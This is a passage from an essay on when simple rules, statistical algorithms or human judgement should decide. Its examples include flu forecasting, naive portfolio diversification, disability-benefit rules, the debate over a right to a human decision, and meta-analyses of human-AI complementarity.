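Gigerenzer and Brighton use London's daily temperatures in 2000 to demonstrate the problem. They repeatedly drew samples of 30 observations and fitted curves of increasing flexibility to them. More flexible curves always fit the sample more closely, but a moderately flexible curve predicted new observations best. Further flexibility made the predictions worse because the curves were fitting random variation in the sample.

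Simple rules for choosing between options can also predict better than more complex methods. Someone using the take-the-best heuristic to judge which of two cities is larger checks one fact at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first fact that distinguishes them. Across 20 studies on various subjects, take-the-best used 2.4 facts on average, compared with 7.7 for linear regression, and predicted new cases more accurately. It ignores how the facts overlap, which keeps its variance low. In one artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed, a version that accounted for the overlaps did better, so they describe every heuristic as a bet on the environment.

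When conditions change, small samples become a problem again. Records from before the change may bias predictions, and there are too few records from after it to keep the variance down. But crude rules can also fail after a change. If patients with the new disease need 16 days on average, the rule that predicts 7 has a squared error of 81. The flexible formula, whose predictions still average 10, has a lower expected squared error of 61, made up of a squared bias of 36 and a variance of 25. A crude rule helps only if it relies on something that still holds after the change.

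### Dividing money equally

A well-known historical example of too little data comes from investment research. In the standard theory, an investor should estimate each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of assets moves together, then calculate the mix that gives the best return for the risk. For 25 assets, that takes 350 estimates. A much cruder rule, which requires no estimates, is to put the same amount of money into each asset.

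In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared equal division with 14 models of this kind on seven sets of data and found that none was consistently better. They calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive similar figures from a formula. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Let *S* be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, and let *δ* be the fraction of it that equal division achieves. For large numbers of assets *N* and months of data *T*, the estimated portfolio beats equal division only if:

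*N*/*T* < (1 − *δ*²) / (1 + *δ*²/*S*²)

If *δ* is 0.85 and *S* is about 0.144, which is close to the figure for large American companies, the right-hand side is about 0.0078, so the investor needs roughly 128 months of data for every asset. The requirement is severe because monthly returns vary so much that even decades of data leave the averages uncertain.

*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. For a set of American industries, the best mix chosen with hindsight would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.55. The mix calculated from the previous ten years achieved 0.06, and equal division 0.22. But in a different dataset, the calculated mix achieved 0.42 and equal division 0.19. No strategy beat equal division on every dataset and measure, though more strategies beat it in at least one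 case than in the original study.

Yuan and Zhou explain part of this pattern. Equal division approaches the best possible portfolio if one common influence drives all the returns and the remaining risks cancel out across many assets. With few assets and a long record of returns, an investor can do better by combining equal division with an estimated portfolio. Equal division is therefore hard for an elaborate model to beat, but an investor who knows how the market is structured may still find something better.

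### Predicting flu from the latest count

Google Flu Trends, which Google ran until 2015, is a case in which conditions changed. It used people's Google searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, describe how the system's designers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. On the following year's data, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

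In 2009 Google's flu model missed the swine flu outbreak, which arrived outside the usual winter season. Google responded by expanding the model to about 160 variables. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. People who weren't ill may have searched for flu because they had read about it in the news, which would have raised the model's estimates.

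Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses one number. Every Friday, American health officials publish the share of visits that were for flu in the previous week, and the rule predicts the same share for the current week. Between 2007 and 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The share itself averaged 1.8 per cent, according to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*.

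This comparison slightly favoured the simple rule, because it used the final official figures, and officials often revise the first ones. With the figures as first published, which were all a forecaster would have had, the rule's error was 0.27 and Google's was 0.42. A regression that also used only the latest count, but with two fitted numbers that the researchers updated every week, did slightly better than the rule, with an error of 0.24.

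In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the economist Jennifer Castle (2021) thinks that the latest-count rule won because it adapts quickly when the normal level suddenly shifts, not because it is simple. If flu visits jump from 2 to 5 per cent and stay there, a model that expects 2 per cent will be wrong by 3 percentage points every week until someone corrects it, while the rule will be wrong by 3 points only in the first week. But the rule also copies the random error in every count, so it is less accurate than a good model when nothing has changed.

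Another result from Katsikopoulos and colleagues supports her. They tried predicting each week's flu from the same week a year earlier. This rule is just as simple, but it relies on old information, and its error of 0.73 was almost twice that of Google Flu Trends. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* also attributes part of Google's failure to the fact that the original model did not adapt to new official counts as a flu season developed.

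The latest-count rule fails when an epidemic is growing exponentially, as Castle points out. If admissions double every week, a hospital that plans for last week's number will prepare for only half the patients who arrive. Someone who understands contagion would expect the growth to continue for a while, and a fairly simple model that a person had designed with contagion in mind would also predict this.

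Gigerenzer told Fractal, an AI company, that there is no evidence that complex models do better than simple rules when the situation is uncertain. Castle's examples suggest this claim is too strong. The winner of a large forecasting competition, the M4, combined a traditional method with a neural network, a flexible model that learns patterns from many examples. The failures of Google Flu Trends involved one model, which Google has retired, so we can't infer from them how later systems would perform.

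### Choosing without probabilities

The hospital still has to choose a policy during the first weeks of the outbreak, when neither its doctors nor its rule can give a reliable forecast. Suppose it is considering two. Policy A applies the winter rule and fills every bed at once. Policy B holds some beds back and reviews each patient after three days. If the disease behaves like influenza, the empty beds under policy B will cost lives. If it doesn't, the winter rule will give many of the beds to the wrong patients. With invented numbers, the expected deaths are:

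| Policy | Disease resembles influenza | Disease does not | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: apply the winter rule | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| B: hold beds back | 20 | 30 | 10 |

If the hospital knew the probability *q* that the disease does not resemble influenza, it could compare the average number of deaths under each policy. Policy A would result in 10(1 − *q*) + 60*q* = 10 + 50*q* deaths, and policy B in 20(1 − *q*) + 30*q* = 20 + 10*q*. Policy A is better only if *q* is below 0.25. One doctor may guess that *q* is 0.1 and another that it is 0.5, and in the first week nobody has the evidence to settle the disagreement.

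The minimax regret rule does not require a probability. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy would have done in the same circumstances. If the disease resembles influenza, policy A has no regret and policy B has a regret of 20 − 10 = 10 lives. If it does not, B has no regret and A has a regret of 60 − 30 = 30 lives. The rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is B.

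This choice makes sense if the hospital can't tell whether the probability is above or below 0.25. If it had good reason to think that *q* was one in a thousand, policy B would lead to almost ten more deaths on average to protect against something very unlikely. Minimax regret doesn't use that knowledge, so it is a poor rule for decisions where the odds are even roughly known.

Robust decision making, the method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes helped to develop at RAND, uses regret as part of a search for policies that perform reasonably well across many possible futures. Analysts simulate a proposed policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the combinations in which it does badly and ask what these have in common. The people responsible then try to repair the policy, and the analysts test the new version.

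In the hospital example, the analysts might find that policy A does badly only when patients stay on ventilators much longer than influenza patients do. The doctors could then propose a policy C, which starts by holding beds back and switches to the winter rule if the first patients recover quickly. Suppose policy C leads to 13 deaths if the disease resembles influenza and 32 if it does not. Its maximum regret is only 3, and on average it leads to fewer deaths than either A or B when *q* is between about 0.10 and 0.78. The two doctors who guessed 0.1 and 0.5 could both accept policy C while still disagreeing about *q*.

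### Rules of thumb are algorithms too

The rule that predicts flu from the latest count is itself an algorithm, and so are take-the-best and equal division. Gigerenzer and his colleagues accept this, and their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022) calls the latest-count rule an example of "psychological AI", which means making computers smart by using insights from how people make decisions.

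Their experiments therefore compare simple algorithms with complicated ones. Nobody in the flu study made a personal estimate each week from the news. The results support preferring simple, adaptable rules when data are scarce or conditions are changing, and they strengthen Dawes's case for adding up a few facts with equal weights. They don't support a judge who overrides a short table of points.

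People can still decide what goes into a simple rule. Managers at an airline told researchers that they treated a customer as lost after nine months without a purchase. When the researchers applied this rule to the airline's records, it misclassified 23 per cent of customers, while a statistical model fitted to half of the data misclassified 27 per cent. The managers' experience was useful for choosing the right fact, the time since the last purchase, and a sensible cut-off, and they didn't need to decide about each customer.

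Software can also calculate regret, and robust decision making would be impractical without it. But the result depends on which possibilities and harms people include. Suppose someone at the hospital suggests a third possibility, that the disease kills quickly unless patients get a bed on the first day, and that 25 people would then die under policy A and 60 under policy B. Policy B's maximum regret rises to 35 while policy A's remains 30, so with only those two policies available, the rule now favours A. No calculation on the original table could have shown this. The table will also count only deaths unless somebody decides to include lasting disability, the claims of infected nurses, and whether any of the harm is irreversible.

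People aren't necessarily the only ones who can frame a problem, since an AI system might suggest scenarios that the doctors have missed. But a longer list of scenarios wouldn't settle the dispute over infected nurses. Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence on whether people still judge unfamiliar events better than AI systems do.

These are mostly policy decisions, which the hospital can make once and revise every few days, without each doctor deciding separately who gets a bed. If all the doctors followed their own hunches, their decisions would be noisy and the hospital would learn more slowly, because it would be harder to tell whether a patient died from the disease or from an unusual decision. A common policy, even a crude one, makes the results easier to compare.

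A fire commander can't call a meeting while a floor is giving way, and nobody has written a rule that covers the building in front of him. Someone has to decide on the spot, and his long experience with other fires makes him the best person available. He should keep the final say in that situation until someone can show that another method does better.

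## The case that people are owed a human decision, however accurate the machine

Some defenders of human judgement would keep people in charge of certain decisions even if a more accurate method were available. They think an institution can wrong someone by the way it reaches a decision, even when the decision is correct.

Suppose a government agency receives 10,000 claims for disability benefit a year, and 6,000 of the claimants qualify. When officials interview the claimants and decide, they wrongly refuse 600 of those who qualify. A statistical rule that uses only the application form would wrongly refuse 360, without paying more people who don't qualify. But a claimant refused by the rule can't argue their case to anyone at the agency with the power to change the result.

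The two methods wrongly refuse mostly different people. Suppose both wrongly refuse the same 100 claimants. That leaves 500 whom only the officials wrongly refuse and 260 whom only the rule wrongly refuses. One of the 260 is a woman whose illness comes and goes. She can walk 200 metres, but then has to spend two days in bed. The form records only how far she can walk, whereas an official would have asked how she felt the next day.

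### Judgement and calculation

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made an early case against handing over such decisions in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and was disturbed that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. He distinguished calculation, which follows fixed steps, from judgement, which draws on what someone has learned from living a human life. He objected to computer judges and therapists mainly because he thought people shouldn't give a computer any task that calls for respect, understanding or love, however well it performs.

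On this view, the agency owes the woman the attention of someone who knows what it is like to be ill and short of money. But officials don't always give claimants that attention. *A Right to a Human Decision*, by the law professor Huq (2020), gives the fullest reply to the arguments for a human decision. Huq won't rely on words like "dignity" until someone specifies what they require, and he cites a survey that found American Supreme Court justices using "dignity" in five senses. According to *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026), Huq also observes that a human administrator can treat a person as a number as easily as a machine can. Some claimants might prefer a form to an interview with an official who suspects them of faking.

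Weizenbaum's argument is stronger for therapy, where the relationship with the therapist may be part of the treatment, than for disability claims, where the claimant mainly needs the money.

### Judging each case on its own merits

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. A statistical rule always generalises, even when given more facts. If a claim form asked about a claimant's bad days, the rule would put her in a smaller group of claimants, but it would still decide her claim using data about that group.

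The woman also loses control over how the agency describes her. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) contrasts the law's traditional attention to the individual with algorithms whose authority comes from patterns in a population. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that relying too heavily on measurable facts can change the decision itself. The agency meant to assess whether the woman could hold down a job, but ended up assessing how far she could walk.

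But people generalise too. An official who believes the woman's account probably does so because he has met similar claimants or knows how such illnesses progress. If he ignored that, he would be guessing. Huq notes that many human decisions also fail to treat people as individuals. Individual justice therefore makes little sense as a way of predicting whether someone will recover, but it makes more sense when an official has to decide whether a rule should apply to a person at all, given what the rule is for.

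*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) defends a more limited claim. It accepts that institutions will use data-driven rules, but proposes considering individualisation, uncertainty and harm when judging whether a rule respects people who may be exceptions to it. An agency following this approach might use the rule to decide routine claims, but have a person review a refusal if the medical records were sparse or the claimant was about to lose her home.

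### A judge who could stand in the defendant's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that whoever judges should also be someone who could be judged. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that she could one day be on trial herself, under the same law and before a similar jury. They think this makes judgement a form of self-rule, and suggest that courts won't be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants. They acknowledge that role reversal wasn't the historical reason for having juries.

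Role reversal doesn't depend on jurors being accurate. In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say role reversal is a reason to keep some human judgement even if machines become demonstrably better by every utilitarian measure.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters for what it achieves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. For example, people who may face a punishment themselves have a reason not to make it cruel, and legislators would still have that reason when writing the rules an AI judge applies.

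Role reversal is also often possible only in theory. A healthy official with a secure salary may never expect to claim disability benefit, so the prospect of changing places may have little effect on how he treats claimants. The argument seems to fit juries better than welfare offices.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez also argue that role reversal encourages mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Huq doubts that mercy can support a right to a human decision. A government can also make initial decisions by rule and grant mercy separately, as it does with pardons. This would at least make it easier to see who receives mercy. If each official decides when to show it, claimants with the same needs may get different answers from different officials.

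### Reasons that a claimant can contest

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems often bypass both the procedures that protect people in individual cases and those that agencies must follow when making rules. A programmer can accidentally change a policy while turning it into code, and a claimant who sees only the result has no way to find the mistake.

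Cox and Huq discuss two women affected by errors in automated systems. Tammy Dobbs had her medical assistance cut in half, and only a lawsuit revealed that the algorithm had ignored one of her health conditions. Catherine Taylor was refused housing assistance in Arkansas after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The agency discovered the error only because one person made the effort to investigate.

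These cases support letting people contest a decision, but part of the reason is accuracy, which appeals can also reduce. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of students who deserve their low grades but whose wealthy parents complain. If the human reviewers give in to some of the parents, the total number of wrong grades may rise.

Suppose officials at the benefit agency hear appeals against the rule's refusals. They correct 120 of the 360 wrongful refusals, but also award the benefit to 200 people whom the rule had rightly refused, so total errors rise by 80. The appeals still do more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful payment (200/120). Whether they are worthwhile therefore depends on a value judgement, as does the bail judges' choice of a threshold.

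A claimant might want a human explanation even if it didn't make the decision more accurate. But the reasons people give may be rationalisations. Officials can hide their prejudices or be unaware of them, and Cox thinks that even an honest, conscientious judge may give reasons other than the ones she acted on.

Cox imagines a judge who is equally torn between two theories of how he should decide a case. The answer is obvious under each theory, but the two answers are opposite. The judge could reasonably flip a coin. He shouldn't mention the coin in his written opinion, because a ruling based on a coin flip would be wrong under both theories. He therefore writes an opinion based on one of the theories, and the losing party reads reasons that didn't decide the case.

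Stated reasons can be useful even when they don't accurately reflect someone's thinking. If the agency tells the woman that it refused her because she can walk 200 metres, she can answer that she can't get up the next day. A tribunal can consider whether that matters without knowing what anyone was thinking. But a computer could print the same reason, provided that fact really led to the refusal, so she needs a person mainly to hear her answer and act on it.

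A separate concern is who answers for a decision. A court can ask an official to defend a refusal, and the agency can discipline her if she can't, which it can't do to a formula. But a minister can answer for having adopted the formula, and one who has to defend 360 wrongful refusals in parliament may be easier to hold responsible than hundreds of officials who each made a few uncounted mistakes. This works only if the law makes a particular person responsible and gives that person the power to change the formula. Adding a reviewer who does little more than take the blame doesn't help.

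### Rule by systems that citizens cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher extends the worry from individual claimants to all citizens. He uses "algocracy" to mean government through algorithms that shape and limit how people can take part in public decisions. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Estlund argues that even if a small group knew which policies would turn out best, it couldn't legitimately rule unless it could justify its decisions in terms other people could understand.

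Danaher holds that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder. He accepts that good results matter too, but not that they justify every way of getting them. For example, it would be wrong to treat witnesses cruelly even if that made verdicts more accurate.

Danaher rejects the objection that people need to understand only roughly what a system does. If an algorithm identifies likely tax evaders, for example, he thinks citizens need to know more than its purpose, because a government with coercive power over them should let them examine and criticise the factors it relies on. He sees three obstacles to this: companies and governments keep many systems secret, machine learning can produce models that even programmers struggle to interpret, and the final result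 may depend on many algorithms interacting.

Danaher nevertheless doubts that people should simply resist these systems. Governments need taxes to pay for public services, and an algorithm may find evasion that an understaffed tax office would miss. If its designers take care to limit bias, it may also treat minorities more fairly than officials do.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads a government to violate people's rights or its obligations to them. An opaque benefit rule would then be illegitimate if, for example, it prevented claimants from discovering unlawful discrimination, but not merely because few people could understand it.

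Danaher's objection is also much weaker against a short table of points, which citizens can examine more easily than an official's hunch. By his own standard, a government might sometimes do better to rely on the table than on the official.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq begins his own proposal by asking what a right to a human decision could mean. People design every machine, so a right such as the European one to refuse purely automated decisions has to mean more than some human involvement. Huq concludes that such a right must require someone to exercise judgement after the machine has classified a particular person. He then asks why the timing should matter so much.

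Huq considers four possible reasons for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to make reasoned and individual decisions, and harmful effects on society. He finds that none of them justifies such a right. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which people could enforce in court. He uses the term to include fair procedure, privacy and equal treatment, which is broader than its usual meaning in forecasting, that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time.

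Under Huq's proposal, the woman with the fluctuating illness could show that the rule fails people like her. If the agency then corrected the rule, everyone with a similar illness would benefit, including those who never complained. A successful appeal to an official might help only her. Huq thinks defenders of human review put too much weight on such immediate gains and too little on how much a machine can improve. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports him, saying we should aim for better machines instead of replacing machines with people.

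Less accurate human decisions can harm people too. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using the tool and returned to human decisions, and it then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents had understandable reasons to want people in charge, but the change probably left some households waiting longer for safe pipes.

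A weakness of Huq's proposal is that somebody has to notice that a rule is failing a particular group, and then prove it. This may take years, and the woman needs her benefit now. Dobbs's case shows how hard it can be for one claimant to discover why an algorithm refused her.

Huq limits his argument mainly to decisions that institutions make in large numbers and for which they have enough past data, such as welfare, hiring and bail. That excludes many of the questions that courts now settle at trial, and he accepts that machines may be unsuitable where a decision depends on a moral judgement.

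### What counts as a better decision

In *The Uncertain Judge*, Cox (2023) thinks that the case for better machines assumes too much about what "better" means. Cox describes a judge who knows all the relevant facts, laws and theories but still doesn't know what she ought to do, and calls this normative uncertainty. It differs from disagreement because someone deciding alone can have it. It also differs from the problem of giving a machine the right instructions, which arises even for people who know exactly what they want.

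Designers usually have to fix a machine's aim before they build it. If they then call it more accurate than a person, they are measuring it against an aim that they should perhaps have left open.

The benefit agency has this problem. Its figures for wrongful refusals came from auditors who counted claimants as disabled if they could not work on most days. Other people think the benefit should also cover anyone who has too many bad days to keep a job. Suppose 600 more people would qualify under this wider definition. The officials already pay 400 of them, but only 60 would be paid under the rule.

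| Who counts as disabled | Officials' wrongful refusals | Rule's wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| People unable to work on most days | 600 | 360 |
| Also people with too many bad days to keep a job | 800 | 900 |

The rule results in fewer wrongful refusals under the first definition and more under the second. Even with better medical records, the agency would still have to decide which definition it should use.

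Cox argues that applying the more plausible definition to everyone ignores how serious each possible mistake would be. Suppose the agency is 90 per cent confident in the narrower definition, and a claimant qualifies only under the wider one. If the narrower definition is right, paying her wastes some public money, which we can count as a harm of 1. If the wider one is right, refusing her leaves a disabled person without an income, which might be a harm of 20. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if the agency pays her and 0.1 × 20 = 2 if it refuses. So the agency should pay her, even though it thinks she probably doesn't qualify.

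This calculation requires a common scale for the two harms. Cox warns that rival moral or legal theories may not share such a scale, and she knows of no settled way to decide without one.

The agency could also write the calculation into the rule and pay such claimants automatically. Cox herself describes newer approaches to AI in which a machine is designed to be uncertain about its aim, act cautiously and ask people what they want. Officials can't leave the question open either, because each has to pay or refuse the claimant. If they settle it separately, their decisions will also vary from one official to another.

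Cox thinks the real issue is how much an institution should decide at once. The makers of a self-driving car have to settle most questions beforehand, because a crash leaves no time to deliberate. Courts may do better to decide one case at a time, since a new case can reveal a consideration nobody had thought of. She doesn't claim to know where to draw the line in general. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* likewise says that whether to delegate depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on how much is at stake.

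Benefit decisions fall somewhere between these two examples. With 10,000 claims a year, the agency needs a common definition of disability to treat people alike. It also needs a way to change that definition in response to an unusual claim.

### What each side has to accept

If officials decide every claim, 240 more people a year will wrongly go without the benefit, on the auditors' definition. People who insist on human decisions may think that being heard justifies this, but the harm falls on the claimants whom officials wrongly refuse, who may never learn that they would have been paid under the rule.

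People who prefer the rule have to tell the woman with the fluctuating illness that nobody will listen to her, because listening to people would lead to more mistakes about others. They also have to defend the definition of disability their figures are based on. If they adopt the wider definition, they can no longer claim to be preventing wrongful refusals.

Several of the arguments for human involvement don't require an official to decide every claim. Weizenbaum's argument does, and so do the arguments from individual justice and role reversal if we take them strictly. These three arguments conflict most directly with accuracy, and they seem weaker for benefits claims than for criminal trials or therapy.

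To meet Citron's concerns about contesting decisions, an agency must give claimants reasons they can understand and let them appeal to someone who can overturn the result. The case for exceptions also supports an appeal. A person need not write the reasons, though, if a computer can report the true grounds for a refusal. With the appeals described earlier, the woman could argue her case to a person, and the agency would wrongly refuse 240 people a year instead of 360, but it would also make 200 more wrongful payments.

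People should write the rule, because someone must answer for it and because it is uncertain what the right rule is. Legislators should decide what counts as disability, for example, defend that choice in public and revise it when hard cases expose a problem. On Danaher's argument, citizens must also be able to understand the rule well enough to criticise it. An appeal can't replace this control, because the official who hears it may have to apply the same bad definition as the machine.

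## The case for sharing the decision

An institution already divides the work if people write the rule and hear appeals while an algorithm decides most claims. Supporters of sharing want people and algorithms to work on the same cases too, in the hope that each will correct the other's errors. A doctor who knows that a patient has refused intensive care can correct the winter rule's result, and the rule can expose a mistake by a doctor who is tired or has given one symptom too much weight. Researchers call it complementarity when the two together do better than either alone.

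Sharing the decision improves accuracy only if the doctor and the rule together make fewer mistakes than either does alone. If together they make fewer mistakes than the doctor but more than the rule, the hospital would be more accurate using the rule alone.

### A hundred cases

Suppose a person and an algorithm answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and all mistakes are equally costly. The algorithm is right in 75 cases and the person in 65, the accuracy rates that Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* uses to discuss this problem. Suppose also that their answers overlap like this:

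| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 55 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 15 |

The person and the algorithm disagree in 30 cases. Someone who always knew which to trust would get all 30 right, plus the 55 that both get right, and score 85. If the person overrides the algorithm whenever they disagree, the score is 65, the same as she would get alone. If she overrides it in a random half of the disagreements, on average she corrects 5 of its mistakes and introduces 10 new ones, for a score of 70.

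If she makes *c* correct overrides and *w* wrong ones, the score is:

accuracy = 75 + *c* − *w*

Overrides help only if more than half of them are correct. She is right in only a third of the disagreements, so she has to choose carefully which ones to override. If she overrides the algorithm 12 times, the score rises to 79 if she is right in 8 of those cases, but falls to 73 if she is right in only 5.

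A score of 85 is possible only because the person and the algorithm make different mistakes. If she were right only when the algorithm was also right, nobody could score above 75 by choosing between their answers.

She also needs a way to tell when to trust herself. Behavioral Scientist doubts that she will have one, because anyone who could systematically predict when the person is right could use that knowledge to improve the algorithm. This objection is good if she sees the same file as the algorithm and only weighs the facts differently, but it is weaker if she has information that never reaches the algorithm, such as something a patient said at the bedside.

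### How often clinicians' overrides are right

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that the same condition holds more generally. Suppose the algorithm is more accurate than the person, and the person never rejects an answer they both gave. Then the two together are more accurate than either alone if and only if most of the person's overrides are correct.

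They also examined seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. An override here means that a clinician kept her first answer although the system disagreed. The last column of this table uses their counts to calculate how many overrides were correct:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were correct |
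|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

In the last three studies, the final decisions were better than those of either the clinicians or the AI system alone. Most overrides in those studies were correct, and the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the system to begin with. In the other four studies, the system would have done better without the clinicians.

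In the knee study by Campagner and colleagues, the radiologists could barely tell when they were right to disagree with the system. They kept their own answer in 91 per cent of the disagreements where they were right and 84 per cent of those where they were wrong. The doctors who examined colorectal lesions kept theirs in 64 per cent of the disagreements where they were right and only 23 per cent of those where they were wrong. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a much more accurate system can discourage clinicians from correcting it, but the radiologists kept their own answer in 87 per cent of all disagreements.

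Five of the seven studies used simulated AI systems. Both studies with a real system were among the three successes, so the failures may partly reflect how researchers designed the simulations.

The spinal X-ray study also shows that a second look can change answers on which the clinicians and the system agree. They agreed on a wrong answer 14 times, and the clinicians' final answer was right in 10 of these cases. But the clinicians also abandoned 16 of the 177 answers that both had got right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity in a way that allows for such results, because the final answer need not match either of the original ones. The limit of 85 in the 100-case example therefore applies only to someone who chooses between the two answers.

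### When people and AI make the same mistakes

Overlapping errors also reduce the benefit of combining numerical estimates. Suppose a person and an algorithm both estimate how long injured workers will be off work. Neither is biased, and each has a mean squared error of 100. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the average of their two estimates has this error:

mean squared error = 100 × (1 + *ρ*) / 2

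With unrelated errors, averaging halves the error to 50. With a correlation of 0.96, it only reduces it to 98.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models on a set of forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.22 when people and models predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Byun and Wilder then tried prompts intended to make the models' errors less like people's, but only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task changed the correlation from positive to negative.

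That prompt asked for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments. The model's own predictions became less accurate but more useful to combine with human ones. The combined predictions had about 6 per cent less error than the human predictions alone, compared with 3 per cent less under the ordinary prompt. An institution that wants an algorithm to advise people shouldn't necessarily pick the one that is most accurate by itself.

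Some theorists blame failures of complementarity on how people use advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that someone who used an AI system's advice perfectly could never do worse with it than without it, because she would give no weight to advice that added nothing to what she knew. But she can weigh the advice properly only if she knows how good it is. Byun and Wilder show that otherwise even a perfectly rational person may have no way of using the advice that is sure to help. In their basic model, she can guarantee an improvement only if:

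*γ* < *δ* × *v*

Here *γ* is the greatest possible covariance between her errors and the system's, where covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. *δ* is the lowest possible covariance between the system's predictions and the truth, and *v* is the fraction of the variation in her predictions due to error. If *δ* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.4, then *γ* must be below 0.2. For a better expert whose *v* is 0.1, it must be below 0.05. So the experts whom an institution would most like to keep in charge are also the hardest to help with advice of unknown quality, which is what most advice is during an outbreak of a new disease.

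### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons between people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

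The combinations of people and algorithms did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, *g* was +0.19, but there were only 34 comparisons, too few to rule out a true gain of zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was still statistically significant.

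The result also depended on who was better at the task. When the person was better, the combination scored 0.46 higher than the person alone, and when the AI system was better, it scored 0.54 lower than the system alone. In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, the AI system 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the system 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, because on yes-or-no questions whoever is more accurate overall is right in most of the disagreements. A less accurate person who often overrules the system will therefore usually make the combination less accurate than the system alone.

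Most of those AI systems predate the wide use of generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found much the same pattern in almost entirely different experiments. Their October 2026 data cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI system alone, and in these the combinations did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (*g* = −0.35).

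AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures for the 2026 analysis. The three researchers checked only small samples of this work, so some figures may be wrong. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used older models than those now available.

Neither analysis shows that an institution should always use the better performer alone. Researchers can identify the better performer after marking everyone's answers, but an institution facing a new kind of case may not know whether the person or the AI will do better. Average scores can also hide rare but very damaging errors. Vaccaro and colleagues said in 2024 that a person who prevents such errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average.

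### Different ways to share

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its output and a person made the final decision. The poor average result is therefore mostly evidence about AI advice, which is only one way to share a decision.

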